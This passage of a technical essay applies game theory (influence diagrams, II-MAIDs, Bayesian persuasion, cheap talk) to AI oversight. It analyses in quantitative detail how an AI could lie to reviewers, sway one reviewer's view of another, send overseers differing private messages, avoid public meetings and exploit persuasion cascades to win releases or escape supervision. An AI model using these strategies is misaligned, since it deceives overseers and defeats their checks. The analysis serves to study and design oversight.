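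### If the AI can commit to a reporting rule

The AI might do better than it does in equilibrium if it could choose a reporting rule, let reviewer 2 learn the rule, and then stick to it. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) describes pre-policy interventions of this type.

| Rule that reviewer 2 knows | Probability of release | Reviewer 2's payoff |
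|---|---|---|
| always tell the truth | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| report approval every time | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| report every approval truthfully, but call one rejection in five an approval | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| misreport one verdict in six, approvals and rejections alike | 0.71 | 0.2 |

These figures assume that reviewer 2 releases the software when he is indifferent. Slightly different rules could make him strictly prefer to release it. Under the last rule, a reported approval makes $p$ equal to 0.7, which is just enough for him to release the software whatever his own signal is. A reported rejection makes $p$ equal to 0.3, so he still releases the software if his signal is good, which then happens 42% of the time. The total probability of release is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.71.

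The AI benefits from reporting some approvals as rejections. If every reported rejection were real, reviewer 2 would always refuse release after hearing of one, but the false ones make a reported rejection less damaging.

If he knows the rule, the overall probability of release cannot exceed 0.71. Whatever he infers from a message, the probability of release is then at most $0.71 + 1.45(p - 0.5)$. This bound averages 0.71, because $p$ averages 0.5.

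The AI would gain 0.21 over its equilibrium utility, which Wolitzky calls the value of commitment. Without commitment, the AI would have an incentive to break the rule when reviewer 1 rejected the software, because reporting a rejection would give it a 38% chance of release, while claiming approval would make release certain.

Training could provide this commitment. If developers freeze the AI's policy after training, and reviewers have time to learn its habits before anyone measures how many releases it gets, training might favour a mostly honest AI over one that always reports approval. This is speculative, but it means adapting doesn't always protect a reviewer. He may know exactly how often the AI lies and still gain nothing from its reports, while the AI gets more releases than it would by telling the truth.

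### What each model shows

The merged diagram has no information link from reviewer 1's verdict to the AI, so the AI cannot have a policy of reporting that verdict truthfully. A modeller could calculate what happens if the AI always reports approval, but not the payoff of 0.3 under truthful reporting. Without that payoff, the modeller can't calculate how much reviewer 2 loses when her information is missing.

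With the reviewers in separate nodes, a modeller can calculate the effect of the believed lie. If reviewer 2 is a chance node that trusts every report, the AI's best policy is to report approval every time, which raises the probability of release from 0.5 to 1. The modeller can also measure the strength of the AI's instrumental control incentive on reviewer 2's belief about reviewer 1's verdict, which the path criterion can't do. If the AI had still reported approval but reviewer 2 had held the belief that a reported rejection would produce, the AI's utility would have been 0 instead of 1. This difference is the same whether reviewer 1 approved or rejected the software, so the incentive is equally strong for true and false reports of approval.

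In the game, once reviewer 2 adapts, the AI's advantage disappears, but his loss of 0.1 remains. The AI's incentive on the message also shrinks. If the AI always reports approval and reviewer 2 would refuse release if he heard of a rejection, the incentive is worth 0.62 to the AI when reviewer 1 approved and 0.38 when she rejected. If reviewer 2 ignores every report, the incentive is worth nothing.

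A company that used only the diagram with separate nodes would therefore predict too many releases over the long run. The equilibrium release rate is 0.5, the same as under truthful reporting, so a company that looked only at that rate might conclude that nothing was wrong. It would also need to check what share of the released software was bad, which is 20% if the AI is truthful and 30% in equilibrium.

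### When reviewer 2 stops deferring

Suppose reviewer 1's signal is still right 80% of the time, but reviewer 2's accuracy $q$ varies. If a truthful AI reports her approval and his own signal is bad, the odds of good software are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

These odds are better than even when $q$ is below 0.8, so he defers to her unless his own judgment is more accurate than hers.

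| Reviewer 2's accuracy | Payoff with truthful reports | Payoff if he believes constant approval | Payoff from his own signal alone | Loss from missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 85% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Above 80%, he follows his own signal whatever the AI reports, so the AI gains nothing by lying, even though the diagram with separate nodes still has a path through his belief to the AI's reward.

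As reviewer 2's accuracy rises towards 80%, he loses less from missing reviewer 1's information. But his loss from believing a lie stays at 0.3, because he overrides his own signal whenever he thinks she approved. If the company trained him from 70% to 75% accuracy, it would halve only the loss from missing information.

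## When overseers hold false beliefs about each other

In the relay game, the AI's lie works only on a reviewer who wrongly expects the AI to tell the truth. An ordinary MAID can represent a reviewer who is unsure whether the AI is honest, but not one who is wrongly certain that it is, because the players in a MAID share a common prior. Incomplete-information MAIDs (II-MAIDs) can represent both. The definitions for II-MAIDs are published, but the results for the relay game are new.

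### Doubt about the AI's honesty

Suppose we add a chance node for the kind of AI to the relay game and keep the same numbers as before. With probability $q$, the AI is honest and reports reviewer 1's verdict. Otherwise, it always reports approval. The AI knows which kind it is, but reviewer 2 knows only $q$. The insurance model in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* has a similar node for whether a customer is willing to switch. The insurers know that 72% of customers are willing, but not which ones.

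An honest AI reports an approval for 80% of good software and 20% of bad software. Allowing for the other kind of AI, the probability of a reported approval is $0.8q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.2q$ if the software is good and $0.2q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.8q$ if it is bad. Good and bad software are equally likely, so the odds of good software after a reported approval are

$$\frac{1-0.2q}{1-0.8q}.$$

If reviewer 2's own signal is bad, he multiplies these odds by 3/7, so he releases the software only if the odds were at least 7/3 before the multiplication. This means $3 - 0.6q \geq 7 - 5.6q$, or $q \geq 0.8$. He therefore releases the software on every report of approval exactly when $q$ is at least 0.8 (assuming that he releases it when indifferent). He always refuses after a reported rejection, because only an honest AI reports one.

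| $q$ | Probability of good software after a reported approval | Releases for an honest AI | Releases for an AI that always reports approval | Reviewer 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 31% | 50% | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 31% | 50% | 0.235 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 50% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 50% | 100% | 0.27 |

When $q$ reaches the threshold of 0.8, a dishonest AI's release rate doubles, but reviewer 2's average payoff doesn't jump.

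Misplaced trust doesn't last long in this model if the reviewer and the AI keep working together. An honest AI reports an approval half the time and a dishonest one always does, so each reported approval halves the odds that the AI is honest. A reviewer who starts out 95% sure of its honesty is only 70% sure after three approvals in a row, and stops deferring. One who starts out 99.9% sure stops after eight. These figures leave out the further evidence he would get from his own signals and from faults in released software. Only a reviewer with $q = 1$ would trust the AI forever, but $q$ is also the real probability that the AI is honest, so his trust would be justified.

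### The common prior

Game theorists usually represent private information with a Bayesian game. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* defines this as a game in which each player has a type and a single probability distribution, the common prior, covers all combinations of types. A player's beliefs about the others are the common prior conditioned on the player's own type. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) calls beliefs consistent if some common prior could produce them this way.

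Gal and Pfeffer (2014) point out in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* that the consistency requirement allows players to have different beliefs only if they have observed different things. Two reviewers who had read exactly the same records could never disagree about how reliable the AI was.

A modeller can sometimes keep the common prior by changing the players' preferences instead. Gal and Pfeffer cite the economist Roger Myerson's result that any finite game with inconsistent beliefs can be converted into one with consistent beliefs and different utility functions. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) proves a related result, in which players share a prior but have suitably chosen attitudes to risk.

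These conversions preserve behaviour but can hide the reason for it. Suppose the AI always reports approval. A reviewer who wrongly trusts its reports releases everything. So does a reviewer who knows the reports are uninformative but loses only 0.4, rather than 1, by releasing bad software, because even with a bad signal he expects to gain 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.02. The company should tell the first reviewer that the AI always reports approval, and give the second a stronger reason to care about faults. Only the first reviewer has a false belief that the AI has a reason to protect.

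### Subjective MAIDs

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop the assumption of a common prior. An II-MAID contains a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which, $S^*$, is the real one. Each subjective MAID combines an ordinary MAID with every agent's beliefs about which member of the set is real. Because each member specifies these beliefs, the set covers what the agents believe about the game, about each other's beliefs, and so on without limit.

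The beliefs must satisfy a coherence condition. If $P_i^S$ is agent $i$'s probability distribution when the subjective MAID $S$ is real, then

$$P_i^S(\{S' : P_i^{S'} = P_i^S\}) = 1.$$

Agents know their own beliefs but can be wrong about everything else, including which variables exist and who observes what. An ordinary MAID is the special case where every agent is certain of $S^*$.

Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that misunderstands the purpose of an evaluation. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It knows which, and reports either high or low. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it; otherwise, it gets −1 and she gets 0. The AI thinks she is testing its capabilities, but she is testing its honesty.

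| | The real game | The game the AI believes in |
|---|---|---|
| The human observes | the AI's capabilities and its report | only the report |
| Deployment is worth 1 to her if | the report is true | capabilities are low |
| Deployment is worth −5 to her if | the report is false | capabilities are high |

Two subjective MAIDs are enough to represent a case where the AI is mistaken about the game and the human knows it. In the MAID for the real game, the human is certain of that game, while the AI is certain of the other MAID. In that other MAID, both players are certain of the mistaken game.

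In one equilibrium of the mistaken game, the AI always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it whenever it does, expecting to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. In the real game, she deploys the AI only when its report is true, so an AI that always reports low capabilities is deployed 90% of the time. The AI expects a utility of 1, but its actual expected utility is 0.8 and the human's is 0.9. Honest reporting would have given each of them 1, so the AI's false belief leaves both worse off.

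No common prior fits this example. A common prior $p$ would have to satisfy

$$p(S') = \sum_{S} P_i^S(S')\,p(S) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } S'.$$

The AI gives the real game a probability of 0 in both subjective MAIDs, so the common prior $p$ must also give it 0, yet the human is certain that the real game is the one being played. Strictly, the argument also needs $p$ to give the real situation some weight, because a $p$ that puts all its weight on the mistaken game satisfies the equation. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook's observation that consistent situations have measure zero among all possible ones, so beliefs picked at random would almost never be consistent.

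II-MAIDs are also provably equivalent to a version of extensive-form games, which represent a game as a tree of moves, in which agents may be unsure which tree they are in and need not share a common prior. The equivalence holds only once each agent has its beliefs, because without a common prior there is no earlier stage at which chance could have assigned them. Translating policies from one form to the other preserves the utility each agent expects. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if it is finite and no agent forgets earlier observations or choices.

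### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak

In a Nash equilibrium of an II-MAID, each agent's policy is a best response given that agent's own beliefs. An agent's policy must also specify behaviour in games that the agent considers impossible, where any behaviour counts as a best response.

In the evaluation example, the human is certain that the AI's mistaken game is not the real one. Her policy for the mistaken game therefore has no effect on her expected utility, so an equilibrium can assign her any behaviour there, even random choices. But the AI plans around this behaviour because it believes she is playing that game. Given what the AI thinks she believes, she should always deploy an AI that always reports low capabilities, and the equilibrium doesn't explain why the AI would expect anything else.

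As a result, Nash equilibrium hardly restricts what the AI does. If the AI expects her to choose at random regardless of what it reports, every reporting policy is a best response. In one equilibrium, it always reports low capabilities and gets deployed 90% of the time, while in another it always reports high capabilities and gets deployed 10% of the time. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing about the AI's behaviour from computing these equilibria.

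### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution for agents whose beliefs about each other go only a few levels deep. At the bottom of the hierarchy (depth 0), an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. The modeller solves it, replaces that agent's beliefs with the resulting policy, and moves up a level. After $k$ rounds, every agent in a hierarchy of depth $k$ has a policy, called a recursive best response.

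In the evaluation example, suppose the AI believes that the human expects truthful reports. It then believes she would deploy it whenever it reported low capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities. In fact, the human predicts this and deploys the AI only when its report is true.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that this solution guarantees common knowledge of rationality. That claim seems too strong, because the modeller assumes the policy at the bottom instead of deriving it, and the result can depend on that policy. If the AI believed that the human expected every report to be the opposite of the truth, it would always report high capabilities and get deployed only 10% of the time. Anyone using the method therefore needs evidence about what people expect by default.

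For the relay game, truthful reporting is a natural starting point.

| Player | Expects | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reviewer 2 | an AI that reports truthfully | release whenever the AI reports an approval |
| Exploitative AI | a trusting reviewer | report approval every time |
| Suspicious reviewer 2 | an exploitative AI | ignore reported approvals and follow his own signal |

The next step depends on how the suspicious reviewer treats a reported rejection. He expects never to see one, so he can't calculate what it would mean. If he ignored it, as he ignores reported approvals, the AI could report anything without affecting his decision. But if he allows even a tiny chance that the AI is honest, he concludes that a reported rejection is true and refuses release. An AI that expects this still does best to report approval every time, so further steps change nothing.

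The following table shows the release rate and reviewer 2's payoff for each combination.

| | Truthful AI | AI that always reports approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reviewer 2 | 50%, payoff 0.3 | 100%, payoff 0 |
| Suspicious reviewer 2 | 31%, payoff 0.25 | 50%, payoff 0.2 |

Trusting a dishonest AI lowers reviewer 2's payoff by 0.2, and distrusting an honest one lowers it by 0.05. He should therefore trust the AI if he thinks it is at least four times as likely to be honest as dishonest, which again gives the threshold of 0.8. But in an II-MAID, the other agents need not share his probability. If he thinks the AI is honest with probability 0.9 and it never is, he expects a payoff of 0.27 and gets 0.

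A modeller who used the published procedure to find this threshold would get a different number. The procedure weights each model by the agent's initial probability for it, without adjusting for how well the model predicted what the agent has just observed. Suppose reviewer 2 has one model with an honest AI and another with an AI that always reports approval, and he sees a reported approval and a bad signal of his own. Releasing the software is worth 5/19 in the first model and −0.4 in the second. With the initial weights, he releases it when

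$$\tfrac{5}{19}\,q - 0.4\,(1-q) \geq 0,$$

or when $q$ is at least about 0.60. But this combination of evidence has a probability of only 0.19 if the AI is honest, compared with 0.5 if it always reports approval. Multiplying each term by these probabilities gives 0.8, as does maximising the expected utility that Foxabbott and colleagues define for whole policies. Until somebody corrects the procedure, it is safer to put doubts about the AI's honesty in a chance node within one subjective MAID.

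### Opinions that the AI can change

Reviewer 2 may also be wrong about reviewer 1's competence. Suppose the AI passes on her verdicts unaltered, but praises her competence after every approval and disparages it after every rejection. If reviewer 2 believes these comments, he releases everything she approves, but follows his own signal when she rejects something. He gets a good signal for 38% of the software she rejects, so the release rate rises from 50% to 69%, and his payoff falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

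An II-MAID can't show this incentive if his opinion of her is only part of his prior beliefs, because those beliefs are fixed at the start and no arrow leads into them from the AI's actions. A chance node for her actual competence wouldn't help, because the AI can't affect her competence. His opinion still needs its own node, as in the single-agent diagram.

His prior beliefs still matter, because they determine whether the AI's comments influence him. If he knew that the AI disparaged reviewer 1 after every rejection and praised her after every approval, he would learn nothing from its comments that he couldn't learn from her verdict. The AI gains only because he wrongly thinks the comments are sincere. So the II-MAID should represent his mistaken belief about the AI as part of his prior beliefs, and his changing opinion of reviewer 1 as a node in the graph.

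A network of influence diagrams (NID) is another way to draw a changing opinion. Each node is a MAID that represents one mental model. Inside these MAIDs, chance nodes called Mod nodes show which mental model a player thinks somebody is using for a decision. The player can also be uncertain about his own mental model.

Other variables can affect a Mod node. In one of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, a toothpaste company's advertising raises the chance of high sales from 50% to 70%, but makes its executives plan production as if the chance were 90%, so the decision to advertise has an arrow to the Mod node for the production decision. Similarly, in the relay game, an arrow from the AI's message to a Mod node could represent the message switching reviewer 2 to a mental model in which reviewer 1 is usually wrong. Every NID can be converted into an ordinary MAID. In the MAID for the relay game, this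 Mod node is a chance node on the path from the AI's decision to its reward.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that NIDs assume a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop that assumption in an example about two baseball managers. Bob thinks a runner is slow, but he is 80% sure that Alice, who manages the runner's team, thinks the runner is fast. He therefore expects her to let the runner try to steal a base, but he takes no precautions because a slow runner will probably fail anyway. In fact, Alice also knows that the runner is slow and doesn't let him try. A more important limitation here is that NIDs lack a rigorous treatment of causality, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out. A modeller would therefore have to check that the arrows represent real effects before looking for incentives.

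Gal and Pfeffer also tested nested reasoning with a program that played rock-paper-scissors by estimating how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning. It beat all ten leading programs from an earlier competition in matches of 3,000 rounds. The test favoured it somewhat, because Gal and Pfeffer limited the other programs' memory to 100 rounds and stopped the competition's winner from switching to random play when it was losing.

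Interactive POMDPs are better suited to opinions that develop over many rounds. They extend the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) defines them so that an agent has beliefs about the state of the world and about the other agents, including what those agents believe. The agent updates all of these beliefs after each observation. For example, Reviewer 2 could gradually lose trust in the AI while the AI kept track of how much trust he had left.

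Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes. This supports drawing the AI's influence on reviewer 2's opinion as a path through the message, with no direct arrow from the AI's decision to the opinion.

The main drawback of interactive POMDPs is the amount of computation they require. If an agent considers up to $M$ models of another agent at each level, reasoning to depth $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ planning problems. With ten models and a depth of three, that is about a thousand problems for a single pair of agents. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls the full method computationally prohibitive, partly because nested beliefs further increase the already large numbers of possible states and histories. An agent that stops at a shallow depth does less computation but may fail to predict an opponent who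 reasons further ahead, as could a reviewer who checks only for simple lies.

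## Voting rules, private messages and the order of persuasion

In the relay game, reviewer 2 has the final say. If several people must agree, an AI that wants a release must also decide whom to approach, in what order, and whether to tell everyone the same thing. Economists have studied these choices for politicians, lobbyists and companies. Their results below are published, but the diagrams, the applications to AI oversight and the numbers about reviewers are new.

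### When both reviewers must approve

Suppose the company releases the software only if both reviewers approve, and nobody sends messages. The reviewers' signals are as accurate as before (80% and 70%), and both reviewers have the payoff that reviewer 2 had in the relay game. In the diagram, J₁ and J₂ are both decision nodes with arrows to the release and no arrow between them.

If each reviewer votes sincerely, approving exactly when their own signal is good, they release 31% of all software. Good software makes up 28 of those percentage points and bad software 3, so the payoff is 0.25.

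Reviewer 2 can do better by always approving. His vote matters only if reviewer 1 approves, and in that case the software is good with probability 12/19 even if his own signal is bad. Reviewer 1 then decides alone by following her signal, which gives a release rate of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.3. Neither reviewer can improve on this by changing strategy alone, so it is an equilibrium. In all other equilibria, nothing is released, for example because each reviewer expects the other to reject everything.

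This is strategic voting, which Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when everyone else votes to convict. Those votes suggest guilt, so the juror may vote to convict despite private evidence of innocence. They show that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. Strategic voting helps the two reviewers because reviewer 2 can leave the decision to a more accurate colleague, which isn't possible for equally accurate jurors who all follow the same rule.

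People do vote this way in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), a large fraction of subjects under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed the other way, although the theory predicted group decisions less well than individual votes. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and gives conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other rule.

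Now suppose the AI can influence both reviewers, perhaps through the summary each one reads. Two paths lead to its reward, D → J₁ → U and D → J₂ → U, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both judgments. But in the equilibrium with releases, reviewer 2 approves whatever he sees, so the AI gains nothing by influencing him and can secure every release by swaying reviewer 1 alone.

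If the AI makes reviewer 1 approve everything, reviewer 2 gets 0 by always approving and 0.2 by voting sincerely. These payoffs match those of the trusting and suspicious reviewers in the relay game, so the threshold is the same. Reviewer 2 should vote sincerely if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the AI has swayed reviewer 1. Otherwise he should always approve, which leaves the company with one check when it thinks it has two.

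Requiring only one approval would not help. Reviewer 2's vote would then matter only if reviewer 1 rejected the software. In that case, even if his own signal were good, the probability that the software is good would be only 7/19, so he would always reject it and reviewer 1 would again decide alone.

### Winning one reviewer through another

In *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007), decision-makers can learn from each other. A sponsor wants a committee to approve a project. Each member will either gain $G$ or lose $L$ from it, and doesn't know which. A member who receives a detailed report from the sponsor can find out by studying it, at a cost of $c$. The sponsor chooses who gets the report and in what order.

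A member who had to decide alone, and who thought she would gain with probability $p$, would behave as follows.

- Without the report, she approves if $p$ is at least $L/(G+L)$.
- With the report, she rejects the project unread if $p$ is below $c/G$, approves it unread if $p$ is above $1 - c/L$, and studies the report in between.

With $G = L = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the three thresholds are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose reviewer 1 gains with probability 0.6 and reviewer 2 with probability 0.4, any project that benefits reviewer 2 also benefits reviewer 1, and both must approve. If the sponsor gives the report to reviewer 2, the project has a 40% chance of approval. Giving it only to reviewer 1 raises that chance to 60%. If reviewer 1 studies the report and approves, reviewer 2's probability of gaining rises to 0.4/0.6, about 0.67, and he approves without reading it. Caillaud and Tirole call this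 a persuasion cascade.

The cascade fails if reviewer 1 is too favourable to the project. Once her probability of gaining exceeds 0.8, her approval no longer raises reviewer 2's probability to 0.5. Above 0.9, she doesn't study the report at all. In either case the sponsor has to persuade reviewer 2 directly, and the chance of approval falls back to 40%. A sponsor should therefore look for the most favourable person who would still check the work and whose approval would convince the others. In a larger committee, this need not be the person with the deciding vote.

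Adding a second veto can even help the sponsor. A reviewer with a 0.08 probability of gaining from the project would refuse to read the report if he decided alone. Suppose a colleague with a probability of 0.15 must also approve. She is willing to read it, and her approval would raise his probability to about 0.53. The project then has a 15% chance of approval instead of none.

The cascade's diagram is D → J₁ → J₂ → U, where the link from J₁ to J₂ is an information link. The AI has an incentive to influence reviewer 1's judgment partly because that judgment affects reviewer 2. In the basic relay diagram, the AI had no such incentive because reviewer 1 had already judged.

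The sponsor can do better still by keeping the reviewers unsure of who has checked. Suppose each reviewer's probability of gaining is 0.4, but would rise to 0.8 on learning that the other one gains. An ordinary cascade succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose the sponsor instead secretly asks only reviewer 1 to study the report 31.25% of the time, only reviewer 2 another 31.25% of the time, and neither of them the remaining 37.5%. A reviewer who gets no request thinks the other may have checked, and is just willing to approve. The project's chance of approval rises to 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 = 62.5%, and in most of the successful cases neither reviewer has studied the report.

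*Consensus Building* calls this constructive ambiguity. The version in the example stops working if the reviewers tell each other before voting whether the sponsor asked them to investigate. An AI that talks to each reviewer separately could produce a similar effect by implying that a colleague may already have investigated.

The sponsor's report is genuine evidence, and in an ordinary cascade the earlier approval really happened. We can't assume the same in the relay example. If reviewer 2 hears of the approval only from the AI, the AI could try to start a cascade by reporting an approval that reviewer 1 never gave. Reviewer 2 would then face the credibility problem of the relay game again.

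### One public test for everyone

An interested party can also influence a group without hiding anything. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants voters to approve a proposal and chooses what test to run on it before they vote. Everyone knows how the test works and sees its result. The voters have no private information, so the kind of strategic voting described above does not arise.

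In the paper's first example, a proposal will give one of three voters a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner, so each expects to lose 0.3. Without a test, all three vote against the proposal. If a test revealed the winner, the two losers would vote against the proposal.

The politician instead chooses a test that truthfully identifies one of the losers, picked at random. The other two voters then have an even chance of being the winner. Each expects to gain (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, so both approve, and the proposal always passes under majority rule. On average, every voter is 0.3 worse off than with no test.

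More generally, Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's influence never leaves a majority better off. It leaves a majority strictly worse off whenever different test results persuade different coalitions. This can happen even if all the voters would agree once they knew the facts.

Unanimity would block the proposal in the example because the three payoffs always add up to −0.9, so at least one voter expects a loss whatever the test shows. A stricter rule can also force the politician to provide a more informative test. If voters rank the possible states of the world in the same order and would agree under full information, they all prefer unanimity to any other voting rule.

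The diagram has one node T for the test result. The politician's decision and the state of the world both affect T, and information links run from T to all three votes, which determine the outcome and the politician's reward. Similarly, an AI that chose which tests to run on its own software could have an incentive to influence every reviewer's vote while needing a different pair of them each time. If a modeller merged the votes into a single node for the majority, the diagram would still show this incentive, but not that the AI can form the majority from different people.

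### A different message for each reviewer

In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) consider a sender who can send each receiver a separate message. The sender chooses in advance how the messages will depend on the facts, and the receivers know this rule. In the basic version, each receiver's payoff depends only on the facts and the receiver's own choice.

Suppose three reviewers have no evidence of their own, and 30% of software is good. The company scores each reviewer on the accuracy of their own verdict, so a reviewer approves if the software is at least as likely to be good as bad. The AI always recommends good software. It can also recommend up to 3/7 of bad software to any one reviewer and still win approval, because at that rate recommended software is equally likely to be good or bad (0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3).

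With a public message, all three reviewers approve together, so the release rate is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With private messages and majority rule, the AI can send each false recommendation to only the two reviewers it needs. When the software is bad, the AI recommends it to a random pair 9/14 of the time, so each reviewer receives a false recommendation 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7 of the time, which is just within the limit. The release rate rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

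| Approvals needed | Highest release rate with a public message | Highest release rate with private messages |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 60% | 100% |
| Two of three | 60% | 75% |
| All three | 60% | 60% |

Private messages give no advantage under unanimity because the AI needs every overseer to approve. Arieli and Babichenko prove a more general result for supermodular utilities, where each approval is worth more to the sender when more people have already approved. The sender then does best by making positive recommendations coincide as much as possible. If the receivers are also alike, *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) shows that a public message does as well as private ones.

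In other cases the gap can be very large. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, give an example where the advantage of private messages grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also show that even approximating the best public message is computationally hard in general, while efficient algorithms can find the best private messages for several common types of objective.

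In the diagram, a public message is one node with information links to all the votes, while private messages are separate nodes M₁, M₂ and M₃, each with a link to one vote. The AI may have an incentive on each message, but it also gains by keeping the reviewers from comparing them. Under the scheme for two approvals, good software gets three recommendations and bad software gets two or none. If the reviewers compared their messages and found that they differed, they would know that the software was bad.

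The scheme also relies on the reviewers caring only about their own scores. If they care about what the company releases, a reviewer's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two approves, which under this scheme happens only with bad software. She should therefore reject software that the AI recommends. Strategic voting protects the company here, whereas in the two-reviewer example it left the company with a single check. Arieli and Babichenko extend their result for supermodular utilities to receivers who affect each other's payoffs, but the extension doesn't cover the majority scheme.

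### Private and public claims without commitment

An AI that can't commit to a rule has to rely on claims that reviewers might not believe. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the classic model. A sender knows which of two states is true and makes a claim about it to two receivers, either separately or together. Each receiver then picks one of two actions, trying to match the state, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each receiver's action.

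For example, suppose an AI knows whether a task is hard or easy. One overseer wants to give the AI a large computing budget only for hard tasks, and another wants to let it work unsupervised only on easy ones. The AI always wants both, but to different degrees.

| | Value of a large budget to the AI | Value of working unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 2 | 1 |
| Easy task | 1 | 2 |

In private, the AI would always tell the first overseer that the task was hard, to get the budget, and the second that it was easy, to avoid supervision, so neither has reason to believe it. If both hear the same claim, the AI can get either the budget or freedom from supervision, but not both. When the task is hard, the budget is worth 2 to the AI and freedom from supervision is worth 1. When the task is easy, freedom from supervision is worth 2 and the budget is worth 1. The AI therefore tells the truth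 in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

A second audience can also make a sender less honest. If working unsupervised were worth 3 to the AI whatever the task, it would always say "easy" in public, and the budget overseer would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when a sender would be honest with one receiver in private, but the other's presence makes its claims uninformative. They suggest that a letter of recommendation may be less honest if its subject will read it.

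In their model, a sender who would be honest with each receiver privately is also honest in public, though honesty in public does not guarantee honesty in private. The first result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gives the sender three types and finds cases where private communication is informative but no public claim is credible.

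Public claims wouldn't help much when two reviewers must both approve a release. The AI benefits from each reviewer's approval whether the software is good or bad, so its incentive to lie to one doesn't offset its incentive to lie to the other.

Even if a public meeting would make the AI honest, the AI may prefer to avoid one. Suppose that without reliable information, the first overseer gives a large budget just in case, and the second leaves the AI unsupervised. The AI then gets 3 by being vague and only 2 by being honest. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example, in which a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted. If both employees would stay while unsure, but the one passed over would leave on learning the truth, the boss may prefer to reveal nothing.

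In a diagram, the public version has one decision node and one message linked to both overseers, while the private version has a separate decision node and message for each overseer. The choice between public and private messages can be an earlier decision node. If the AI makes this choice, it may have an incentive to address the overseers separately.

### Whether a trained AI can commit

The models differ in what the interested party must fix beforehand.

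| Model | What the sender commits to |
|---|---|
| Farrell and Gibbons | nothing |
| Caillaud and Tirole | who gets the report and when, sometimes chosen at random and in secret |
| Alonso and Câmara | a test whose result everyone will see |
| Arieli and Babichenko | how likely each private message is, given the facts |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model has no sender, so the question doesn't arise.

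Commitment requires the sender to settle on a policy before learning the facts, and the receivers to know that policy. Freezing the AI's policy after training largely meets the first requirement, but reviewers still have to learn what the policy is. Dughmi and Xu mention a standard argument that commitment can arise on its own when the parties interact repeatedly over a long period, because the sender wants to stay credible. The argument applies better to an AI that works with the same reviewers for months than to one they consult once.

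Reviewers who receive private messages may need to know less than it seems. If a reviewer's payoff depends only on his own verdict, he needs to know how often the AI's recommendations to him are right, but not what it tells anyone else. He could learn that rate from his own records, as long as somebody eventually finds out which software was good.

Freezing an AI is not enough to commit it to a public test, because it may still be able to see the result before deciding whether to show it to the reviewers. The company would need to run the test itself or record every result somewhere the AI can't alter. If the reviewers don't yet know the AI's habits, Farrell and Gibbons's model is probably the better starting point, and the models with commitment give an upper estimate of what the AI could achieve.

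### Overseers with aims of their own

So far, the interested party has tried to influence the overseers, but overseers who disagree about what an AI should do also have reasons to influence the AI. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends CIRL, the game in which a robot learns what one human wants, to several humans. Each human demonstrates what they want, and the robot then acts to maximise a measure of their combined welfare.

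Each human cares only about their own reward, so they may benefit from giving a misleading demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, if the humans care little about the demonstration itself, any deterministic method that never rewards strategic behaviour either allows only two outcomes or lets one person dictate the result. They also simulated two humans and a robot on a small grid, and found that whether the second human did best by demonstrating honestly depended on what the first one wanted.

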